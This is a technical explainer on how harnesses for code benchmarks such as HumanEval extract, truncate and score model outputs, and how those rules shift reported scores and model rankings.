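A harness for chat models normally lets the response run to its end and then extracts the code from the fences. With a single block this is easy, but chat models often write several. Here is a possible response to HumanEval's Problem 13, with comments in place of the fences and the prose:

```python
# first block: draft
def greatest_common_divisor(a, b):
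    for d in range(min(a, b), 1, -1):
        if a % d == 0 and b % d == 0:
            return d
# (prose: the draft returns nothing if only 1 divides both)
# second block: final answer
def greatest_common_divisor(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
# third block: usage example
print(greatest_common_divisor(25, 15))
```

A harness that extracts the first code block tests the draft. The first test uses 3 and 7, whose only common divisor is 1, so the draft fails. This is a false failure, because the model rejected the draft and a user would copy the second block.

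Taking the last block leaves only the `print` line. If the harness tests that line without the prompt, the program stops with a `NameError`. If the harness puts the prompt in front, as OpenAI's does, the function exists but returns `None`, because the prompt contains the function's header and docstring, and Python accepts a docstring as a complete function body. The log then looks the same as for an ordinary wrong answer.

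Joining all three blocks works in Python, because the second definition replaces the first and the `print` call is harmless. In Java, C++, Go or Rust, the two definitions would cause a compile error. Joining also keeps any faulty assertion or non-terminating call in the usage example.

The table shows how the three rules treat common kinds of response. It assumes Python, a faulty draft and a harmless usage example.

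| Blocks in the response | First block | Last block | All blocks joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| draft, final answer, usage example | fails | fails | passes |
| correct answer, usage example | passes | fails | passes |
| draft, final answer | fails | passes | passes |
| correct answer, faulty alternative | passes | fails | fails |
| helper function, entry function | fails | fails | passes |

Taking the last block that defines the entry function is usually better. This rule passes the first three responses in the table. It fails the response with a faulty alternative, since only the prose identifies the recommended version. To pass the last response, the harness must also include the helper function from the other block. It could follow the calls, as didi's tool does, but that tool keeps the first definition of each name, so running it on all the blocks joined together would select the draft.

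The harness also needs a rule for whether to prepend the prompt to the extracted code. In Python, prepending it is usually safe. If the model has written the whole function, the new definition replaces the one in the prompt, and the program keeps any imports or helper functions from the prompt. If the model has written only the function's body, the program needs the prompt. The harness must then keep the block's leading spaces, because calling `strip()` would remove the first line's indentation and cause a syntax error. In languages with braces, prepending the prompt to a complete function leaves the prompt's own function unclosed, so the program doesn't compile.

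### How harnesses find the code

Inspect Evals, an evaluation library in current use, tries to avoid the problem through its instructions. Its latest release, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), came out on November 23. According to the library's documentation page, Inspect Evals' *HumanEval*, the default prompt asks for only the function's code. A model that follows this instruction writes no draft or usage example, but models don't always comply, which is why EvalScope gives the same instruction and still extracts code from Markdown blocks. Evaluators can also replace Inspect's prompt and scorer, so the library's name alone doesn't identify the rules behind a score.

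Arthur Bench's *Code Evaluation*, a guide to another evaluation library, has an example with GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model. Its prompt insists on markers around the code, but the software then deletes the markers instead of using them as boundaries. All the text stays in the program, so one sentence of explanation causes a syntax error. The deletion is a plain text replacement, which can also damage correct code:

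- It removes the word `python` together with the line break after it. If a comment ends with that word, the next line of code becomes part of the comment.
- It removes one space before every `def`. A nested function that should start four spaces in then starts three spaces in, which is normally an indentation error.
- The same replacement turns `return default` into `returndefault`, which Python treats as an undefined name.

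Guidance's *Example*, a 2023 notebook for a library that controls text generation, avoids having to choose among code blocks. It starts the model's response with a short introduction, the opening fence and the HumanEval prompt. The model continues inside the function, and the closing fence serves as a stop sequence, so the model cannot write a separate draft before the answer or a usage example after it. However, the stop list also contains `def test` without a preceding line break, so a nested helper function called `test_divisor` would end generation in the middle of the answer. The method also requires software that lets the evaluator write the beginning of the model's response.

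Most other extraction scripts use a pattern that matches an opening fence, often with the name of the language, and then the shortest stretch of text up to the next three backticks. If the pattern requires the label `python`, it misses blocks labelled `py` and blocks with no label. A script can fall back on any fenced block, and then on the first function in the text.

The pattern also fails when the code contains three backticks, as a function that processes Markdown might. A model can correctly enclose such code in a longer fence, because a Markdown fence closes only at a line with at least as many backticks as the opening one. *ep*, a change to the source code of the Zed text editor, includes tests for this. One test has a block that opens with five backticks and contains several runs of three. The function that extracts the last block must return all of it, but a search for the next three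 backticks would cut it short.

If the token limit ends the response before the closing fence, the extraction pattern matches nothing, even when the function is complete. In that case, the harness can treat everything after the opening fence as code and remove any unfinished tail with the methods used for base models.

### A line break inside the reasoning

A reasoning model works through the problem in writing before it answers, usually between two tags that the harness can recognize. A stop sequence that is active from the start can match in this text. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found an extreme case when they audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. Most of the benchmarks' 48,662 questions are multiple-choice, and the rest ask for short answers, such as the category of a software weakness, rather than code.

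One of the eight, RedSage-Bench, stops generation at the first line break, which suits a model that replies with a single letter. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, begins with its reasoning and produced a line break before any answer. All its outputs were empty, so it scored 0.0% on each of the benchmark's five parts.

Berriche and colleagues then removed the stop sequence, allowed enough tokens for the reasoning to finish, and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answer. They kept the questions, prompt and extraction rule the same. The model's average score rose to 85.9%, ranging from 81.4% to 90.1% across the five parts. They found this failure in only one of the ten models, so the stop sequence had also distorted the comparison between models.

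HumanEval's stop sequences are rarer than a line break, but they are common in reasoning about code. A model that sketches `prime_fib` before answering is likely to begin a line with `def`, `if` or `#`, which would end generation before the answer.

The harness that Berriche and colleagues built sets no stop sequence during generation. It deletes the reasoning first and applies any marker only to what remains. For a code benchmark, the corresponding order is:

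1. Let the model write until it produces the end-of-sequence token or reaches the token limit.
2. Remove the reasoning.
3. Extract the code from the answer.
4. Remove excess code from the extracted block.

They also require locally run models to generate at least 50 tokens, which prevents empty answers but would be a poor choice for code. The body of `greatest_common_divisor` is shorter than that, so a base model that would otherwise stop after it must generate excess code.

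The audit also shows how much the extracted answer can depend on where a harness looks for it. In one task, the prompt asks models to end their response with a formatted string that rates a vulnerability. Berriche and colleagues applied two extraction rules to the same stored outputs. One searched only the final line, and the other took the last such string anywhere in the response. The rules disagreed on 30.4% of the outputs where at least one of them found a string. In one response, the model gave the correct string and then continued with unrelated text, so the final-line rule found nothing. A rule that takes the last code block fails for the same reason when a usage example follows the answer.

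Rankings also changed when Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks under their standardized harness. Nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. But the harness changed several settings at once, including prompts, token limits, extraction and scoring, so these changes can't be attributed to stop sequences alone. Qwen3.6 rose by only one place on RedSage-Bench, which suggests that its original rank there did not come from the 0.0% run.

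### When reasoning reaches the token limit

Without stop sequences, the token limit is the main safeguard against endless output. A reasoning model's limit usually covers both its reasoning and its answer, so a limit that is ample for code alone can run out before the model answers.

A token limit can be too low for the model to run. SecEval, another benchmark in the audit, allows five tokens, which is enough for a few letters. The service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The harness stored the error messages as answers and found a few correct letters in them, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%.

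Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger token limit on code problems in *GVS5H*. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, the 100 most recent hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and ran each problem five times. Pass@1 was 66.8% with a limit of 128,000 tokens and 70.0% with a limit of 250,000.

Both scores come from the same responses. Gao and colleagues generated them with the higher limit, cut them at 128,000 tokens and extracted the code again. This is a fair substitute for a second run, because the model had no information about the limit and so could not have adapted to it. It also rules out random variation between two sets of responses as a cause of the difference in scores.

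The higher limit helped less than one might expect:

| Limit | Responses that reached it | Responses without any code | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 150 of 500 | 35 of 500 | 66.8% |
| 250,000 tokens | 124 of 500 | 21 of 500 | 70.0% |

Nearly doubling the limit let only 26 more responses finish. Some of the others would probably not have finished at any limit. In eight responses, the reasoning became unstable and used up all 250,000 tokens without producing a program, and one of these repeated the same phrase 7,743 times. On another problem, the model had found the right approach but spent the rest of its tokens questioning edge cases. The limit is at least partly the cause of a failure if the model was about to finish, but the model itself is the cause if it was repeating itself.

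At the lower limit, at least 115 of the 150 cut-off responses contained some code. The harness extracted it from the unfinished answer or, if there was no answer yet, from the reasoning. Gao and colleagues say that many of these responses already contained a complete solution, which the model kept checking until it ran out of tokens. The score of 66.8% therefore depends on extracting code from cut-off responses as well as on the token limit.

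Berriche and colleagues, by contrast, use a language model to judge the answers and tell it to ignore anything that appears only in the evaluated model's reasoning. In one case, Llama-3.3 first named the correct weakness category, then contradicted itself and never settled on an answer, so the judge marked it wrong. This stricter rule is easier to justify for pass@1, because a user who received only the reasoning would still have to work out which draft to trust. Searching the reasoning is still useful for finding out whether the model reached a solution at all.

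The same limit can affect models very differently. Neither of the two GPT-5.6 models in the study reached the 128,000-token limit, and Claude Fable 5 reached it in three of 500 responses. Comparing these models with Qwen3.8-27B therefore partly measures how well each one brings its reasoning to an end.

The company that runs the model may also impose a lower output limit than the evaluator requested. Gao and colleagues ran the older Qwen3.6-35B through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different providers, and requested a limit of 128,000 tokens. On one problem, the output stopped mid-reasoning at 32,768 tokens. With reasoning on, the model returned non-empty responses to 34 of 100 problems and solved 26, compared with 85 and 35 with reasoning off. These were single runs, but they suggest that the score was lower with reasoning on because answers were missing, not because the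 model programmed worse.

### Diffusion models fill a fixed window

A diffusion model fills its blank positions in an order that depends on its own predictions, sometimes several at a time. In *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking*, Ben-Hamu, Gat and colleagues (2025) studied how to speed this up in the base versions of two 2025 models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B. Each model had a window of 512 positions for its answer to a HumanEval or MBPP problem. Dream's MBPP answers averaged only about 50 tokens, so most of the window held text that the tests didn't need.

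An ordinary stop sequence doesn't work for diffusion models, because they can generate the marker before the answer is complete. The MBPP prompt contains four worked examples that each end with `[DONE]`. A left-to-right model writes this marker after its code, so generation can stop there. A diffusion model may fill in `[DONE]` while the code before it still has gaps, so stopping then would leave the program incomplete.

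The usual practice with diffusion models is to fill the whole window and then cut the text at the end marker. Ben-Hamu and colleagues propose stopping once the marker is present and every position before it is full. By then the answer can no longer change, so stopping early gives the same program as cutting later. They applied this rule to finished outputs to calculate how many steps it would save. When Dream filled one position at a time on MBPP, the full window took 512 steps, and the rule would have ended generation after about 102 on average. Pass@1 was 58.8% either way.

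Even 102 steps is about twice the length of the average answer. Repeating the instructions after `[DONE]` was often easy for the model, so it did this before it had finished the code. A diffusion model can thus write excess text before the answer is complete, which a left-to-right model can't do. Ben-Hamu and colleagues reduced this by making the model fill the window in blocks of 64 positions, from left to right. The average fell to about 65 steps, and the score stayed at 58.8%.

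Choosing a stop marker raises the same problems for diffusion models as for other models. For LLaDA on HumanEval, Ben-Hamu and colleagues treated the answer as finished at the end-of-sequence token or at three consecutive line breaks (two empty lines). Python's style guide recommends this spacing between top-level functions. Cutting at that marker would remove a helper function placed below the answer with the recommended spacing, but keep one that follows after a single empty line.

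Dream's raw output on HumanEval scored about 8% below the result its developers reported. The gap arose because Dream sometimes put its code inside code fences, and the tests counted those answers as failures. The fixed window was not the cause. After Ben-Hamu and colleagues extracted the function from the fences, the gap shrank to less than 2%.

Extracting code from Markdown fences was unnecessary for LLaDA, and for Dream on MBPP, where the worked examples show the model what format to use. It was needed for Dream on HumanEval, whose prompt has no such examples. Dream was a base model, so an evaluator who applied this step only to chat models would have missed the problem.

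## How much the rules change scores and rankings

Truncation can add almost nothing to one model's score and ten percentage points to another's, which is enough to change their order if the two models are close. The most detailed evidence for code comes from Wen and colleagues, who tested their repair tool LlmFix with and without its truncation step.

### How many failures come from unfinished functions

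Wen and colleagues ran 14 models from 2023 on HumanEval, ten times each. Of the 22,960 completions, 12,837 failed. They sorted the failures by the error that Python reported:

- 8,171 (63.6%) were failed assertions, mostly because the function returned a wrong result.
- 2,916 (22.7%) were undefined names, for example because of a missing import.
- 739 (5.8%) were syntax errors.
- The rest were less common errors, such as timeouts.

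Some of the syntax errors came from unbalanced brackets or quotation marks. Others came from overflow, which truncation can fix: the model kept writing functions until the token limit cut one off. The census doesn't count the two causes separately, so overflow caused at most 5.8% of the failures, or 3.2% of all completions. That is up to about five problems in an average run of HumanEval.

This ceiling applies only to unfinished code. If excess code replaces a correct helper function with a faulty one, as the second `is_prime` does in the `prime_fib` example, the census counts the result as a failed assertion.

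### Removing only the truncation step

LlmFix also corrects indentation, filters out some statements and adds missing imports. Wen and colleagues measured each step's contribution by removing one step at a time. The table shows average pass@1 in percent without the truncation step and with the full tool, and the losses in percentage points.

| Model | HumanEval, no truncation | HumanEval, full | Loss | MBPP, no truncation | MBPP, full | Loss |
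|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.56 | 72.62 | 0.06 | 64.40 | 72.18 | 7.78 |
| Phind-CodeLlama-34B | 68.47 | 71.40 | 2.93 | 57.28 | 61.44 | 4.16 |
| WizardCoder-34B | 66.19 | 67.44 | 1.25 | 56.60 | 61.12 | 4.52 |
| WizardCoder-13B | 54.49 | 55.91 | 1.42 | 51.12 | 54.00 | 2.88 |
| CodeTulu-2-34B | 53.84 | 55.06 | 1.22 | 54.38 | 59.30 | 4.92 |
| CodeLlama-Python-34B | 47.93 | 54.63 | 6.70 | 49.80 | 57.24 | 7.44 |
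| Phi-2 | 42.31 | 52.01 | 9.70 | 44.06 | 51.18 | 7.12 |
| WizardCoder-7B | 47.74 | 51.52 | 3.78 | 50.32 | 54.42 | 4.10 |
| Phi-1 | 49.70 | 51.04 | 1.34 | 47.02 | 49.32 | 2.30 |
| CodeTulu-2-13B | 45.79 | 50.55 | 4.76 | 51.60 | 53.52 | 1.92 |
| CodeLlama-Python-13B | 41.58 | 44.51 | 2.93 | 46.92 | 52.46 | 5.54 |
| CodeTulu-2-7B | 40.55 | 43.84 | 3.29 | 48.04 | 49.36 | 1.32 |
| Phi-1.5 | 34.88 | 40.43 | 5.55 | 38.50 | 43.86 | 5.36 |
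| CodeLlama-Python-7B | 37.62 | 39.88 | 2.26 | 42.36 | 48.04 | 5.68 |

Wen and colleagues report the losses as percentages of the full tool's score. On HumanEval, they range from 0.08% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 18.65% for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The average over both benchmarks is 7.6%.

The effect of truncation on a model's score also depends on the benchmark. Without truncation, GPT-3.5-turbo lost practically nothing on HumanEval but 10.78% of its score on MBPP, so a model that doesn't need truncation on one benchmark may still need it on another.

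Part of each loss from omitting truncation may come from other repairs that are possible only after truncation. On MBPP, ten of the 14 models scored within 0.4 points of their completely unrepaired result when LlmFix applied every repair except truncation. One likely reason is that Python can't run a program that ends with an unfinished function, so it never reports the missing import that LlmFix could have added.

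The HumanEval losses also add up to about 774 completions, slightly more than the 739 syntax errors in the census. Random variation could explain the difference, since the scores with LlmFix come from new runs. The indentation step may also break some code that truncation then removes.

### Phi-1 and Phi-2 change places

Without truncation, Phi-1 leads Phi-2 on HumanEval by 49.70% to 42.31%, a gap of 7.39 points, or about twelve problems. With truncation, Phi-2 leads by 52.01% to 51.04%, a gap of 0.97 points, or fewer than two problems.

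The lead of 0.97 points is small compared with the differences between runs. With the full tool, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.71 points for Phi-1 and 1.55 for Phi-2. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is therefore

√((0.71² + 1.55²) / 10) ≈ 0.54

Phi-2's lead is about 1.8 times that, which is weak evidence that it is really ahead. If scores are independent and roughly normally distributed, Phi-1 would still score higher in nearly three out of ten comparisons that use one run of each model.

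Phi-1's 7.39-point lead without truncation is much more secure. The standard deviations of the unrepaired runs were 1.04 and 3.13 points, and if the spread without truncation was similar, the lead is about seven standard errors. Truncation therefore clearly removes Phi-1's lead on HumanEval, but it doesn't clearly put Phi-2 ahead.

The same reversal on MBPP is more convincing. Phi-1 leads by 2.96 points without truncation, and Phi-2 leads by 1.86 points with it, which is more than four standard errors.

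Phi-2 overtakes Phi-1 only when LlmFix applies all three of its steps. If it keeps truncation but skips either of the other two, Phi-1 stays ahead on both benchmarks.

Most of the HumanEval ranking is the same with and without truncation. The top five models keep their places, and only six of the 91 pairs of models change order. In the clearest change, CodeLlama-Python-34B scores 1.77 points below Phi-1 without truncation and 3.59 points above it with truncation.

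Wen and colleagues also tested six models from the DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3 families, released in 2023 and 2024, with all the repairs on and with all of them off. The repairs raised the models' HumanEval scores by 3.2 to 10.0 points but did not change their ranking.

### When a rule change reverses an order

Suppose model A leads model B by L problems, and the evaluator switches to a better rule. For each model, the new rule recovers r false failures and removes p false passes, so the model's total changes by r − p. B overtakes A if

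(r_B − p_B) − (r_A − p_A) > L

If the two sides are equal, the models tie. Here is an example with HumanEval's 164 problems:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems passed under the old rule | 100 | 94 |
| False failures recovered | +3 | +12 |
| False passes removed | −1 | −3 |
| Problems passed under the new rule | 102 | 103 |

A gains a net two problems and B gains a net nine. The difference of seven is larger than A's lead of six, so B moves ahead by one. If the new rule had recovered only ten of B's false failures, B would have reached 101, and A would have stayed in front.

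Models keep their order if they all gain the same number of problems. If both models gain nine, they finish with 109 and 103, and A still leads by six. The average gain therefore doesn't show whether a ranking will change, because that depends on how much the gains differ between models.

By the same condition, B can't overtake A if A's lead is larger than B's false failures and A's false passes combined. Correcting every mistake would raise B's score by at most the number of its false failures and lower A's by at most the number of its false passes.

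Scores can rise by large, unequal amounts without changing the models' ranking. *Selection Without Signal, Recovery Through Expression* (İşcan, 2026) applied a more thorough extraction method to stored answers from three small models and renamed functions whose names didn't match the tests. For each problem, the experiment took the first of eight completions to pass the visible tests, then checked it on a larger hidden set.

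On HumanEval+, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B went from 29 to 41 solved problems and Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B went from 114 to 115, so the Qwen model's lead fell from 85 problems to 74. On the 370 MBPP+ problems in this experiment, the DeepSeek model gained 33 and the Qwen model gained 3, which reduced the lead from 71 to 41. No model lost a problem, because İşcan used the new method only when no completion had passed the visible tests after ordinary extraction. The experiment could therefore recover false failures but not remove false passes.

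Parser errors can also produce many false passes. In SWE-bench, coding agents try to fix real problems in software projects, and a program called a parser then reads the test results from a log. *UTBoost* (2025) reports that the original parser missed many results and in one case read an ordinary message as the name of a test. A corrected parser exposed 64 wrong patches that had counted as passes in the Lite version and 79 in the Verified version. Whether such errors change a ranking depends on how many each agent has.

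### Why published scores are hard to reproduce

Wen and colleagues could compare their unrepaired results with published HumanEval scores for ten of the 14 models. On average, their scores were about 84% of the published ones, with gaps ranging from 2.2 points for GPT-3.5-turbo to 14.1 for WizardCoder-34B. The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.989, but four of the 45 pairs of models change order. For example, WizardCoder-13B leads GPT-3.5-turbo by 64.0% to 60.3% in the published scores but trails it by 52.1% to 58.1% in the reproduction.

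Wen and colleagues suggest numerical precision as the likely cause of the gaps between their scores and the published ones. Post-processing is at least as plausible, because six of the ten models exceed their published scores with LlmFix on. But this doesn't show that the original evaluators used similar rules, since LlmFix also adds missing imports. The three WizardCoder models and Phind-CodeLlama remain below their published scores. All four had been fine-tuned, and the prompt format may have contributed to their gaps.

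Szalontai, Márton and colleagues (2025) separately tested several possible reasons why published scores differ in *Investigating Reproducibility Challenges in LLM Bugfixing on the HumanEvalFix Benchmark*. HumanEvalFix adds a bug to each of HumanEval's reference solutions and asks the model to repair it, and the harness then runs the original tests. In 18 papers, they found 26 models with scores from at least two sources, and the scores differed significantly for 16 of these models. The published results for DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-1.3B, for example, ranged from 9.1% to 48.9%.

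They then ran 11 models themselves, changing one setting at a time. Their baseline used the prompt format each model's developer recommends, a limit of 2,048 tokens, and no random sampling. The table shows the average change relative to the baseline score.

| Change | All models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 512 tokens | −20.63% | −21.37% |
| Generic prompt format | +2.54% | −7.26% |
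| Sampling at temperature 0.2 | −0.95% | +0.40% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.8 | +7.94% | +3.63% |
| 32-bit precision (fp32) | −2.22% | +1.61% |
| A different 16-bit format (fp16) | −1.59% | +2.82% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | −0.95% | +3.63% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | −13.33% | −8.47% |

The token limit had the largest effect. The lower limit, 512 tokens, was the harness's default and covers both the prompt and the answer, so a long prompt leaves less room for the repaired function. Changing the precision without compressing the weights had a small effect, so precision is a less likely explanation for the gaps in Wen's study, although the two groups used different benchmarks and mostly different models.

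The token limit alone also reversed an order. With fp16 precision, the recommended prompts and no sampling, the results were:

| Model | Solved with 512 tokens | Solved with 2,048 tokens | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma-Instruct-7B | 63 | 77 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-6.7B | 52 | 80 | 28 |

CodeGemma leads DeepSeek-Coder by 11 problems at the lower token limit, but DeepSeek-Coder leads by 3 at the higher one. The order also reverses with the other two uncompressed formats. With the generic prompt, DeepSeek-Coder leads at both limits, so whether the token limit changes the ranking depends on the prompt.

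Szalontai and colleagues tried every combination of their settings and reproduced 16 of 32 published scores. Some of the other scores may be mislabelled. For example, one paper reports 16.4% for the base version of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, which they could reproduce only with the instruction-tuned version. Their own results for the instruction-tuned version ranged from 15.9% to 29.3%, so none of the settings they tried explains its lowest and highest published scores, 9.1% and 48.9%. They didn't vary stop sequences or extraction rules.

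They also noticed that 34 of 85 published scores don't correspond to a whole number of solved problems out of 164. A score of 44.9%, for instance, falls between 73 and 74 problems. They suspect rounding mistakes or confusion with another benchmark. But averaging over several completions per problem can also produce such scores. With 20 completions per problem, 44.9% is possible.

Extraction failures don't always explain why two studies report different scores. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) repeated an earlier code-generation study with GPT-4o. It dropped 23 tasks because code extraction had failed, but its scores were still 6.5 points lower on average than the original study's on the same 195 tasks.

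### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies of newer models also find mostly modest changes and a few large ones. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, compares published scores with new ones from a single evaluation procedure. The median difference over 18 comparisons was about two points, but Dream-7B's HumanEval score fell from 57.9% to 44.5%. The paper attributes this to different choices in generation or post-processing. Extraction is one possible cause, because Ben-Hamu and colleagues closed most of a similar gap for Dream by extracting the function from its output. The four diffusion models with HumanEval scores in both sets kept their order, though Dream's lead over the next model, LLaDA, shrank from 22.5 to 11.0 points.

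*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026) compared two scoring programs on the same stored answers to 421 HumanEval and MBPP problems. The answers came from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions with further training, which often produced invalid code in this run. One program couldn't process the tests for eleven HumanEval problems and marked every answer to them wrong, while the other ran those tests normally.

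The correction raised the original model's pass@128 from 41.57% to 44.18%, a gain of exactly eleven problems. The other two models gained the equivalent of six and seven problems. The same fault had affected all three models, but it had lowered the score most for the original model, which could solve the most problems. At pass@1, the correction increased that model's lead over the weakest model from 20.95 to 22.32 percentage points. The models ranked in the same order with both programs.

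This kind of fault tends to make models look more similar than they are. Fetanat also found that the prompt had a much larger effect. The study's MBPP prompts didn't give the function name that the tests expected, so a correct function with another name failed. When new prompts included the name, the original model's pass@128 on MBPP rose from 12.45% to 79.38%.

The treatment of missing answers can also change a ranking. In the LiveCodeBench experiment by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 70.4% and Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.8% with a limit of 128,000 tokens. They also calculated scores using only the responses that contained code. Luna stayed at 70.4% because all its responses contained code, but Qwen rose to 71.8% and moved ahead. Leaving out responses without code is a poor basis for a ranking, since it rewards a model for giving no answer to problems it can't solve. But it shows how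 much of the score difference comes from missing code.

Uneven effects also matter when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) measured how often models filled a gap with exactly the reference code. Cutting the output to the reference's number of lines raised the base models' scores by 6.3 points at 3 billion parameters and 6.0 at 7 billion. After fine-tuning, the same cut added only 0.7 and 0.4 points. At both sizes, fine-tuning therefore appears to add 5.6 points more on raw output than on cut output, because the models have also learned when to stop. In the infilling tests by Gong and colleagues, a similar imbalance reversed the order of CodeLlama-13B and InCoder-6B.

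Studies of coding agents often call the tools, prompts and control software through which a model works on a task a "harness". According to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the scores that *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists for Claude Opus 4.5 differ by 5.7 points between two harnesses (52.1% and 57.8%). *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) finds that the better harness depends on the model. However, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code rank in the same order with each of three harnesses. Because the harnesses differ in much more than output handling, these results provide little evidence about the effect of stopping rules.

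### Multiple-choice tests

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) also changed the harness settings while keeping the models the same, but tested only multiple-choice questions. Its experiment, the fragility grid, ran 12 models on 3,679 questions with 26 combinations of answer order, prompt format and scoring method. Four models came first under at least one combination. Two of them led 24 combinations between them, usually by a wide margin, and the other two led one each, by one question and by three.

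Parupudi found that the scoring method mattered most, meaning whether the harness reads the answer a model writes or compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. In 2023, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* described a similar problem with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% with one implementation and 48.8% with another, which put it behind Falcon-40B. Code benchmarks that run unit tests don't involve this choice, so the size of these effects doesn't apply to them.

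## Checking an evaluation and reporting its rules

Evaluators can test their stopping and post-processing rules before publishing a score, and they can do much of this testing without running a model. They first have to decide what the score should measure, because a rule that suits one purpose can be wrong for another.

### A correct solution or usable output

A score can measure whether a model finds a solution or whether its output runs without editing, which also requires the model to stop in the right place. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, advises evaluators to settle such questions before they run anything.

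The argument for measuring only the solution, and not whether the model stops after it, is that stopping is easy to fix. A coding tool can delete excess code automatically, and a base model's failure to stop is weak evidence of how it will behave after further training. It also helps to know why a model fails, because a developer would fix a wrong input or output format differently from a wrong algorithm. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025), a study of failures on code benchmarks, treats correct algorithms with the wrong input or output format as a separate kind of failure.

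The argument for measuring usable output is that somebody has to clean up the raw response. If a program pastes a model's response straight into a file, one sentence of explanation breaks the build. Excess code also wastes time and money. When the prompt asks for a single code block with nothing after it, a lenient harness gives equal credit to models that follow the request and models that ignore it.

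| | To measure solutions | To measure usable output |
|---|---|---|
| Excess code | remove it | leave it in |
| Token limit | high enough that few answers reach it | the same as in the intended product |
| Format | find the code wherever it is in the answer | accept only the format the prompt asks for |
| Missing imports | supply common ones in the prompt | add none |

The choice of extraction method can greatly affect measured accuracy. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) had eight open models translate programs between languages and found that the models often ignored formatting instructions. Their extraction method scores each line, adding points for signs of code, such as brackets and keywords, and deducting points for signs of prose, such as a typical opening phrase. Using it changed measured accuracy by a relative average of roughly 53%, presumably because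 many translations were correct but hard to extract.

For base models, scoring only the solution is usually more informative than also counting stopping and formatting. For chat models, it is worth reporting both scores, which the harness can compute from the same outputs. The difference shows how much the model loses through poor stopping and formatting. Whichever scores are reported, every model needs the same scoring rules. NAAIMES allows prompts, but not scoring, to differ between models if the goal is to find out what each can do.

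### Testing the cleaner without a model

The harness should save the raw text of every completion and the reason it ended: the end-of-sequence token, a particular stop sequence, the token limit or a server error. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) calls missing context the most common obstacle to analyzing logs. The harness should also record how it extracted the code, as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* did, so that evaluators can separate formatting failures from reasoning failures.

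Next, the evaluator runs the benchmark's reference solutions through the whole harness as if a model had written them, and every solution should pass. For a chat benchmark, the evaluator first adds an introductory sentence and code fences to each solution.

This test can expose rules that look sensible. de Bekker (2024), in *AI for Software Engineering*, a thesis on code benchmarks, describes a cleaner that finds the last `return` statement in the function and deletes every line after it. The following function is correct:

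```python
def primes_below(n):
    return [
        k for k in range(2, n)
        if all(k % d for d in range(2, k))
    ]
```

Taken literally, the rule cuts a multi-line `return` statement after `return [`, which leaves a syntax error. De Bekker also checked the results by hand, which should catch such cases, but applying the rule to a reference solution with a multi-line `return` would reveal the problem before any model had run.

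The harness also has to reject bad programs. Fetanat tested a harness on all 421 reference solutions, and they all passed. Programs that returned nothing, exited early or faked the success signal all failed. An older scorer in the same project could define HumanEval's test function without ever calling it. A deliberately wrong program can expose that fault, which reference solutions can't reveal because they pass whether or not the tests run.

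Reference solutions contain no excess code, so the evaluator then adds some. The table gives the expected results for a Python answer to `prime_fib` that calls a helper function, `is_prime`, defined below `prime_fib`. The answer is correct in every row except the last.

| Added code | Measuring solutions | Measuring usable output |
|---|---|---|
| exact copy of `is_prime` | pass | pass |
| second, faulty `is_prime` | pass | fail |
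| complete second class | pass | pass |
| unfinished function | pass | fail |
| incorrect `assert` | pass | fail |
| correct second `prime_fib` after a wrong first one | fail, if it counts as an extra attempt | pass |

Compiled languages need their own table because they reject some code that Python accepts. Adding each of the first five items to a correct solution for every HumanEval problem gives 820 test programs.

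The evaluator should compare the individual results, because an overall score can hide a lot of damage. Fetanat added an extra bracket to about 60% of 13,472 stored answers. The share of valid programs fell from 99.5% to 39.9%, but pass@32 fell only from 42.8% to 41.1%, because one intact correct answer was enough for a problem to count as solved.

### Rescoring the same outputs

Once the harness passes these tests, the evaluator generates the model's completions once and scores them under several rules. Any difference then comes from the rules. Here is an invented example with two base models, HumanEval's 164 problems and one completion per problem:

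| Invented results | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Completions that reached the token limit | 118 | 9 |
| Solved, raw output | 34 (20.7%) | 92 (56.1%) |
| Solved, HumanEval's five stop sequences | 101 (61.6%) | 97 (59.1%) |
| Solved, following the calls | 108 (65.9%) | 99 (60.4%) |
| Changes between the last two rules | 8 to pass, 1 to fail | 3 to pass, 1 to fail |

Thirteen results differ between the last two rules, so the evaluator can read them all. Suppose the eleven new passes all needed a helper function that the stop sequences had removed, and in the two new failures the cleaner had kept a long stretch of irrelevant code instead of the answer. The evaluator would fix the cleaner and score the outputs again, giving 109 and 100.

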